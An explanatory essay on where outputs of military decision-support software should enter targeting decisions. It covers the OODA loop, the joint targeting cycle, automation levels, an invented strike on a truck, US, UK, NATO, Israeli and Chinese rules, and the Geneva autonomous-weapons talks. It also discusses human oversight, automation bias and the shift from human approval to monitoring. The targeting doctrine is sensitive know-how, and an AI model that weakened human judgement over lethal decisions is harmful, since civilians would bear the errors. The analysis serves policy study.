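# Where machine outputs should enter military decisions: rules, designs, reasons and objections

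## What is a military decision cycle, and where can a machine's output enter it?

A military decision cycle is the series of steps an armed force repeats to gather information, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. The steps repeat because each action changes the situation and produces new information. Software now helps with many of these steps. It picks out vehicles in drone video, combines reports from different sensors, proposes targets and recommends weapons. Commanders remain answerable for the decision to use force. A machine output's entry point is the step at which it reaches the people deciding, and armed forces, lawyers and engineers disagree about where that point should be.

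The same pattern occurs outside targeting, though most of the argument is about targeting because mistakes there kill people. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that such software can help with nearly any process in which people interpret large volumes of mixed data, assess a situation, decide and act.

### Four descriptions of the cycle

The best-known description of a military decision cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, devised it to explain why one side in a fight outpaces the other. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it in the light of experience and expectation. Boyd thought orienting mattered most. A side that goes round the loop faster acts before its opponent has understood the situation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues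 (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use the loop to show where decision-support software fits. Militaries have had such software since the 1970s. It sifts raw intelligence and builds a picture of the battlefield in the observe and orient steps, then generates and ranks courses of action in the decide step. The loop is a way of thinking about a contest, not a formal procedure, and critics doubt that real decisions divide so cleanly.

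The US Army plans operations with the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: the staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, war-games them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval of one, and writes the order. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action for this process. He sees a gain in speed but warns against treating war as a calculation, since morale, surprise and the enemy's reactions are hard to measure. If software generates the courses of action, the staff can war-game and compare only those, unless someone on the staff adds another.

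For choosing and striking targets, US and allied forces use the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance, including priorities and criteria for identifying targets.
2. Staffs develop targets: they study the enemy's systems, pick out the parts that matter, check them against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and put them in order of priority.
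3. Analysts compare the available weapons and other capabilities with each target.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staffs assess the result, which feeds the next round.

The phases can overlap. A target nomination is a proposal that a person or object be considered for attack. The Joint Chiefs distinguish deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up or change during current operations, usually within 24 hours. The same general standards of diligence apply to both, but staffs may know less about a dynamic target when they strike it.

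According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, that 2018 edition is the latest open to the public, although the Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions that the service's targeting manual has adopted from the joint publication. The six phases are still a sound guide to the structure, but some of the wording has changed.

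The kill chain is the sequence of steps for handling a single target: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Operators find something that may be a target, fix its location and identity, and keep track of it. In the "target" step, they choose a weapon, check restrictions and obtain approval. They then engage the target and assess the result. For dynamic targets, this chain runs inside phase 5 of the joint targeting cycle. Not all allies define the chain the same way. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), includes a formal reservation by Italy, which adds an "exploit" step and places positive identification, the point at which forces must be sure of what they are looking at, in the fix step.

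All four descriptions can apply to the same operation. A staff might use the planning process to decide to cut the enemy's supply route, the joint targeting cycle to choose which depots and bridges to hit, and the kill chain to strike one convoy that appears on the road. Afterwards, an analyst might use the OODA loop to explain why the enemy reacted too late.

### Four stages of automation

None of these descriptions separates the kinds of work a machine can do. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a human factors paper from 2000 that divides automation into four stages. Information acquisition is sensing and filtering, information analysis is combining data and drawing inferences from them, decision selection is choosing among actions, and action implementation is carrying out the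 choice.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-level scale for decision selection. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle levels matter most for targeting. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it executes that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it executes.

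The stages map onto the targeting cycle roughly as follows.

| Stage of automation | Place in the joint targeting cycle | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Phase 2 (collecting on possible targets); phase 5 (find, track); phase 6 (collecting on the result) | A marked vehicle in drone video |
| Information analysis | Phase 2 (target development); phase 3 (estimating effects); phase 5 (fix); phase 6 (assessing damage) | A link between the vehicle and a phone call |
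| Decision selection | Phase 2 (nominating, ranking); phase 3 (weapon options); phase 4 (assigning forces); phase 5 (target) | A ranked list with a recommended weapon |
| Action implementation | Phase 5 (engage) | Release and guidance of the weapon |

Phase 2 appears in three of the four rows, so a rule that admits machine outputs "in phase 2" would admit both a tool that sorts photographs and a tool that proposes whom to attack. Phase 1 appears in none of the rows. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that meaningful machine support for setting overall aims is still more an aspiration than a reality, although war-gaming software may influence those aims indirectly.

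### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that processes data to inform or advise a person who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two by when they are used in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way, whereas decision support can be used during target development, execution and assessment. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, but the same error in a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output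 and acts on it.

In practice, the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is blurred. Blanchard and Bruun cite the US Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator fires at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system fires on its own. Switching modes moves the same hardware from one category towards the other. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The word "support" can also understate what these systems do. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that decision-support systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can narrow the human role in decisions that carry legal weight.

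People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop watches and can interrupt, and a human out of the loop does neither. On the ten-level scale, level 5 is a human in the loop and level 6 is a human on the loop. Official wording does not always follow this usage. The April 2026 US doctrine, as Bloomberg quotes it, describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and contrasts them with systems in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. A commander who approves a strike that software proposed is in the loop on the usual definition, but it is much less clear whether that commander "initiated" the strike.

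Approval is also worth little if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An officer can therefore accept 95 per cent of a system's proposals without bias if those proposals are right, but shows bias by accepting one despite an available report that contradicts it. Experimenters have studied when this happens and how the order of judgement affects it.

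### One truck, from detection to strike

An invented example illustrates the entry points. At 06:40 a drone films a flatbed truck under trees beside a farm road. Nobody had planned to strike the truck, so it falls under dynamic targeting.

**Detection.** Software draws a box around the vehicle and labels it "truck, 0.9". An analyst must still judge whether that score is reliable in this location. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image model trained on Houston would not necessarily perform well on Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. The label also doesn't show whose truck it is. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out at a 2023 conference panel that detecting the shape of a tank is not a legal judgement about whether forces may attack it at that moment (summarised in Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support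 Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*).

**Fusion.** Twelve minutes later, an antenna picks up a phone call from near the farm. A man says that "the load" will move before noon. Software links the call to the truck and scores the link at 0.8. It also infers from his words, again at 0.8, that the load is rockets. The analyst has to judge whether the man was in the truck or in the farmhouse, and whether he meant rockets or something harmless, such as onions. The software produced the claim "this truck carries rockets" by combining the video and the call, neither of which contained it.

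**Nomination.** The system could now open a target folder, fill in the coordinates and propose the truck as a munitions carrier. The staff must still judge whether attacking it would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. The law of war permits attacks on an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even if the truck meets that test, it may be a poor target, for instance if following it would lead to the depot.

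At the **ranking** step, software places the truck third on a list of forty. Someone must judge whether the weights behind the ranking match the commander's current priorities, and what the list leaves out. An officer who has time to review only the first ten entries will not consider the other thirty. Blanchard and Bruun note that a prioritisation tool influences which potential targets its user sees at all.

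**Weapon pairing.** The system recommends artillery, which can fire in two minutes, over an armed drone, which needs eight. Probasco and colleagues list target selection and weapon pairing for artillery among the proposed or already available uses of decision support. A person must weigh the six minutes saved against the shell's larger blast, and remember options that a pairing tool may not offer, such as waiting until the truck has left the farm.

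**Expected civilian harm.** Software uses building outlines, the time of day and the blast radius to estimate that the strike would cause between zero and two civilian casualties. The staff must judge whether the data are current, because a displaced family may have moved into the farmhouse last week. The strike must then pass the legal test of proportionality, under which the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The software can estimate the harm, but the commander has to decide whether it is excessive, because that requires comparing unlike things.

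**Approval.** The commander receives a one-page summary that recommends a strike. By now six outputs appear to agree, but they are not independent, since everything after fusion depends on the detection and the link. If each score is an accurate probability, conditional on the one before, the chance that the object is a truck, that the call came from it, and that the load is rockets is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58, even though no single score on the screen was below 0.8. The commander must judge the whole chain, and needs time and access to the underlying material to do so. Klonowska, a legal researcher on the panel Woodcock summarised, observed that having one, three or five hours to decide with such a system greatly changes how a person can interact with it.

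**Strike.** Guidance software can keep the weapon aimed at the truck and might flag people walking towards it. Somebody must still judge whether the facts have changed since approval, and call off the strike if they have. If the commander had instead approved a type of target in advance, such as any flatbed of this class on this road before noon, a weapon that then found and hit the truck by itself would be an autonomous weapon system. A human would have made the judgement earlier and in general terms, and no one would have decided whether to strike this particular truck. After the strike, software can compare images from before and after, but someone has to establish whether the truck was carrying rockets, because a strike counted as a success without that check may be added to the data used for the next detection.

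### Who approves, at which step, and in what form

Arguments about human control often treat three questions as one: who approves the strike, at which step the machine output arrives, and in what form. In the truck example, the same colonel can approve the strike in every version, even though the output arrives at different steps and in different forms. In one version, software only marks vehicles, and analysts do the rest by hand. In another, the colonel's staff first learn of the truck as a finished nomination. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales who spoke on the same panel, argued that this difference matters for catching mistakes, because detections pass through several people who can notice an error before a decision, while a machine that selects actions leaves much less opportunity for people to do so.

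A machine's output can take different forms at the same step. At weapon pairing, the colonel might see one line, "artillery, recommended", or a table of three weapons with the arguments for and against each. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, told the panel that listing pros and cons lets users be more critical and overcome the system's mistakes, whereas the simplest design gives only the action with the highest probability. Woodcock also reports that if the system gives too much explanation, the user has no time to consider it. All of these arrangements satisfy a rule that a human must approve each strike, so such a rule doesn't settle where the machine's output enters the decision or what form it takes.

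## What do governments and armed forces prescribe?

Most official texts leave open when software may first influence a strike. Governments have written far more about who is responsible for one. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, May 2026) that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they can use AI.

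Governments often require that a person approve a strike, whatever the software did beforehand, or they state a value such as responsibility and let commanders work out how to apply it. A government could go further and fix an entry point, a step before which a machine's output must not reach the people deciding. None of the best-known public texts does this for conventional targeting, though Israel's rule for its intelligence analysts comes closest.

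### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.) Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon that leaves room for judgement can comply even if its operator uses very little. A separate clause requires the people who authorise and operate these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

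The directive's requirement depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which it doesn't define. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had carried the phrase over from 2012 and missed a chance to clarify it. Some vagueness is defensible. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to act, and the level of judgement that suits them would be reckless when deciding whether to strike a truck parked near a farmhouse. But the directive gives officers no guidance on when analysts should first see a target recommendation.

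The firmer rules are about approving a type of weapon before anyone uses it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they fire at objects rather than people.

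The directive also requires the operator's interface to show which actions the system will perform and which fall to the operator, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. These rules govern the form of a machine's output, but they apply to a weapon's controls. By the time anyone uses those controls, information about the target has usually passed through several other people and displays.

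None of this requires a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Three years later another official told Lyngaas that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's main procedure, which is for approving weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

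The directive's exclusions matter more for entry points than its rules do. It doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. In the case of the truck on the farm road, the software that detected the truck, linked it to a phone call, nominated it as a target and ranked it third of forty is not a weapon, so the colonel's staff could use it without consulting the directive. The directive would apply, at most, to whatever hit the truck.

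A set of values covers the rest. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of 2020 call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and under them, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how project teams treat those tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI weapon or tool. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office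 that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

The review covered ten of more than 300 projects, too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

### Strategy, doctrine and a presidential order in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out an AI strategy whose main theme was speed. It announced that the department would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by KJZZ. One of the strategy's priority projects is a network of AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of the kill chain. That range covers every step of the truck example and several steps before it. The plan is an ambition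 rather than a rule, but it comes closer than any other American text to specifying where machine outputs should enter military decisions, and it would have them enter at every stage.

The joint targeting doctrine lays out the procedure step by step, so one would expect it to give a more careful answer. The Pentagon approved the latest revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public knows it only through Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI that would initiate actions while people monitor it. On the ten-level scale of automation, that is a move from level 5, where a person must approve an action, to level 6 or beyond, where a person can at most veto it. The document goes further in a sentence quoted by NDTV: future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

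The same document contains warnings, which are quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a longer version of the Bloomberg story. The military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders stay responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use.

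The doctrine gives AI some modest jobs, such as checking whether target data from several platforms agree, or closing gaps in intelligence. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped for more of this. For instance, software could check a proposed target against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The machine output would then enter the decision after a target had been nominated, as a test of the nomination rather than its source.

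None of the published warnings specifies what a staff officer should do at any particular step. The doctrine seems to acknowledge this gap, since it states that reliance on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any. Unreleased pages may be more specific. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is an approval rule with an undefined limit, since someone has to decide which decisions are critical.

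On 25 June, the Pentagon announced a set of AI tools that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. It said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, described the aim as "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" (NDTV). A commander who chooses among options assembled by software exercises judgement only over those options.

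The guidelines that the doctrine calls for might have come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Under the updated directive, the Pentagon is to adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that preserve the chain of command and commanders' authority over operations. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop satisfies that definition, which doesn't require approval before each action.

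A week later Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could put US troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Tan argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul.

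The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive had appeared in public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but no report of that had surfaced either. Meanwhile, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the officials in charge want it to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building unmanned systems rapidly and at scale, and doesn't mention human judgement.

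### A limit set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to an armed force can also try to set limits through its terms of use, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did with the Pentagon. According to The Straits Times, the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" over the demand. The dispute went to court and was still there in May 2026, when Lyngaas described a "messy legal battle".

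Anthropic's condition concerned the final decision. Lyngaas's sources say that US forces in the Iran war used tools including Claude much earlier in the cycle, to sift data and flag potential targets for commanders, and the condition does not affect that use. So on this point, even a supplier prepared to fight its customer in court was asking for human approval rather than for machine outputs to enter the cycle later.

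The June memorandum makes such limits harder to set. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that a mission depends on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, and a contract clause about permitted uses isn't obviously the same as a power to switch the system off. Still, few suppliers will want to risk their contracts to test how the rule applies.

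### What "human-centric" means elsewhere

British, NATO, Israeli and Chinese texts all give people a central place. They don't agree on what the people are for.

The UK's Ministry of Defence set out its AI policy in 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The first of its five principles, human-centricity, is a duty to assess how AI-enabled systems affect people, for good and ill, over the whole life of the system. The policy addresses human control separately, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits that someone sets on the weapon's operation beforehand, so a person need not approve each strike.

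This wording has confused the British debate. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. Read strictly, the 2022 text contains no such requirement. Al Carns, the armed forces minister at the time, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries won't observe the same limits. He added that this did not contradict government policy (in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports both remarks). As the policy is worded, he had a point, because almost any arrangement can be appropriate to some context.

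JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, turns the principles into duties for the staff who buy, build and run AI. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and manage risks, including ethical ones, from design to disposal. The directive covers AI across defence, not only weapons, so it applies to the detection and ranking software that the American directive leaves out. A project team could use JSP 936 to consider where an output should enter a decision, but it doesn't require them to do so or prescribe an answer.

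British critics want more. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observed in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new government had strengthened its commitment to its predecessor's ambitions. In November, Overton (2026) raised concerns in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, about human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure bears directly on human-centricity as the ministry defines it, because without such records the ministry has little basis for assessing how its systems affect civilians.

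NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase the Pentagon used in 2020, and for clear human responsibility. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are statements of values, and they are deliberately broad because some thirty governments had to accept them.

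In a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces described their information systems as tools for analysts in the process of identifying targets. The statement said the military's directives require analysts to independently examine the identified targets and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. Of these texts, only this one places a person's work at a recognisable step, between a machine-assisted identification and a decision to strike.

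The rule still doesn't fully set an entry point. It allows the software's output to come first, with the analyst checking it afterwards, and the published wording doesn't define an "independent" examination. An analyst might rebuild the case from the raw intercepts, or might read the machine's file and agree with it. A human-first order would require the analyst to reach a judgement before seeing the proposed name. How analysts applied the rule in Gaza is a separate, disputed question.

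China's published positions refer to people most freely. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for a "people-centered approach", meaning that AI should increase human wellbeing. On military use, a working paper that China submitted to the UN weapons talks in 2022 proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can evolve through its own learning beyond what people expect. Other autonomous weapons are acceptable if they remain under human control, which includes a person being able to suspend them at any time.

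Very few weapons would meet all five conditions, and a designer could escape the ban by adding a stop button. These are also diplomatic positions, and they don't show what Chinese doctrine requires of an officer working at a screen.

The truck example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the colonel's staff first learn of the truck from a finished nomination, and the colonel signs after two minutes. NATO's principles allow this if the colonel is accountable and the staff can deactivate the software. The British policy allows it if someone judges it appropriate to the context. The Chinese working paper doesn't apply, because no autonomous weapon is involved. Only the Israeli rule requires a step that is missing here, an analyst's own examination of whether the truck is a lawful target.

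### The weapons talks in Geneva

The international talks focus on autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair revises as negotiations proceed. The December 2025 version used the standard of context-appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force. Successive drafts attached practical measures to that standard, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

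Those measures suit the problem they address. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. The person therefore has to make a general judgement in advance. Limiting the weapon to one road for two hours makes its behaviour easier to foresee. Such a rule limits how much a single human decision can cover, but does not address how the person reached that decision.

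The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says the report sets out "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted states to turn these into a binding protocol within a year. According to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, the agreed text includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which had been a main point of dispute. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

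The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries had asked for legally binding rules soon. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Because the treaty works by consensus, a few objections were enough to block it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying *The Guardian*, describes Russia as the state that actively drew out the proceedings.

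The conference did agree on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports two reactions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had supported a call to negotiate in a General Assembly committee the month before. A text is therefore unlikely before 2028, and it is not yet known whether it will be legally binding.

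### Why decision support falls outside

Even a strict, binding protocol would probably not cover most of the targeting cycle, because the expert group's subject is autonomous weapons, which don't include decision-support systems. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) applies this distinction to the two best-known cases, the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel. Both reportedly helped generate lists of people or objects to attack, but neither counts as an autonomous weapon because people made the decisions and carried out the strikes.

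Blanchard and Bruun explain why the talks focused on autonomous weapons. These weapons gave diplomats a clear and dramatic example of military AI, and a forum for discussing weapons already existed. Interest in decision support grew later, largely because of reports from Gaza and Ukraine. Rules written for weapons won't do much for decision support, because the two need different safeguards. For autonomous weapons, the safeguards are limits on the weapon and ways to stop it. An error in decision support does harm only through a person, so users must be able to challenge, correct or disregard what they see.

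They give governments three options: add decision support to the existing weapons talks, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and the weapons already under discussion could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend most firmly that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed. They also suggest that policy debate could examine how and when people interact with these systems, and how the division of tasks between human and machine changes during a targeting cycle. These topics are very close to the question of where machine outputs should enter military decisions, which no negotiating forum has taken up.

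The closest thing to an international forum on military decision support is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. REAIM covers military AI in general, which includes decision support. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit calls for appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. *Responsible by Design*, the report that REAIM's commission of experts published in September 2025, places responsibility across the whole life of a system, beginning with the people who design it.

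That emphasis is useful because the designers of a targeting tool decide much of what appears on the screen, and when, long before a commander sees it. But the REAIM texts are voluntary statements of values and don't specify any step in the cycle. The United States and China, whose signatures would matter most, also both declined to join the latest declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026.

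## What legal and ethical reasons are given for limiting where outputs enter?

Governments are more ready to require human judgement than to explain its purpose. The purpose matters because a colonel who is there to catch mistakes needs the underlying video and time to study it, whereas one who is there so that a court has somebody to try needs little more than a signature on a form. Lawyers and philosophers give four kinds of reason for keeping machine outputs away from some steps: legal duty, responsibility, the dignity of the people killed, and the skill of the people deciding. In the case of the truck on the farm road, these reasons don't all support keeping outputs out of the same step.

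### Duties that fall on people

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, regulates attacks by giving duties to people. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Under the rule of distinction, they may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so somebody has to establish what a possible target is. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, for example by waiting or changing the weapon. They must also apply the proportionality test and reject an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm.

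The argument from these duties to a limit on machine outputs has four steps.

1. The duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. A program can't owe a duty or stand trial for breaching one.
2. Meeting the duties takes evaluation as well as measurement. Whether two deaths are excessive depends on what the strike would achieve.
3. People meet a duty to evaluate only if they weigh the considerations themselves. Endorsing a finished result isn't enough.
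4. A machine's output may therefore inform the evaluation but may not take its place.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defends this conclusion in its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC holds that commanders may use computer estimates of damage, but that a person must determine that a target is lawful. It is most cautious about tools that predict or recommend. A label such as "armoured fighting vehicle" describes what a sensor detected. By contrast, the ICRC gives the example of a tool that predicts, with 85 per cent confidence, that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. That output already includes a judgement on distinction and a choice of weapon.

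Step 3 is the weak point, because commanders routinely endorse work that others have done. Intelligence officers identify the target, a lawyer advises on it, and the colonel doesn't repeat their work. If endorsing a captain's conclusion can satisfy the duty, the argument holds only if endorsing a program's conclusion differs in some way that matters. One difference is that the captain owes the duty too, and can tell the colonel which parts of the case were doubtful. When software replaces the captain, one fewer person weighs the case, and nobody automatically takes over that work.

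On this argument, software may detect the truck, link it to the phone call and estimate the blast. It may also nominate the truck as a target, if a person then verifies the target from other material. The ICRC thinks that relying on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a military objective is unlikely to meet the duty. The argument rules out using software to supply a legal conclusion, such as "valid military objective" or "proportionate", that nobody re-examines.

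Dorsey and Bo worry about whether that later check happens. Their case study is the reported Israeli use of decision-support systems since October 2023, and they argue that system error, cognitive bias and speed can each distort oversight. One army's reported practice is good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it happens elsewhere.

The law also gives a reason to let outputs enter decisions. The ICRC acknowledges that commanders have to assess the information available to them from all sources. A staff that had reliable software for spotting civilians but left it switched off would struggle to show that it had taken all feasible precautions. These rules therefore give little support to a general ban on early outputs.

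### The reasonable commander and the casualty estimate

Lawyers judge a proportionality decision by the standard of the reasonable military commander. They ask what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time. The standard leaves room for experience and honest disagreement, but sincerity alone doesn't satisfy it. It also doesn't depend on the outcome. If a commander reasonably believed that a farmhouse was empty, the later discovery of a family there doesn't by itself make the strike unlawful, but a commander who never asked whether it was occupied is in a weaker legal position.

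*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) places the proportionality judgement in phase 4 of the joint targeting cycle, when the commander decides and assigns forces. Casualty estimates arrive in phase 3, so the commander already has one when starting to weigh the strike. This raises the question of how the estimate might affect the judgement.

For the truck, the software estimated zero to two civilian casualties. The colonel can use that figure to inform a judgement by finding out what it is based on and what it leaves out, and then asking what destroying the truck is worth, but lets it replace that judgement by only checking that the number looks small. Dorsey also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. On learning that a family of six may have moved in, an anchored colonel might raise the estimate only from two to three. She presents this as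 a risk of the software, not as an effect measured in commanders at work.

Displacement can happen without artificial intelligence. In 2011 the United States introduced the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which let a commander approve a strike without going to a higher authority if the number of expected civilian deaths was below a set limit. The Pentagon had dropped the measure from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey argues that today's decision-support systems apply the same logic faster and more widely.

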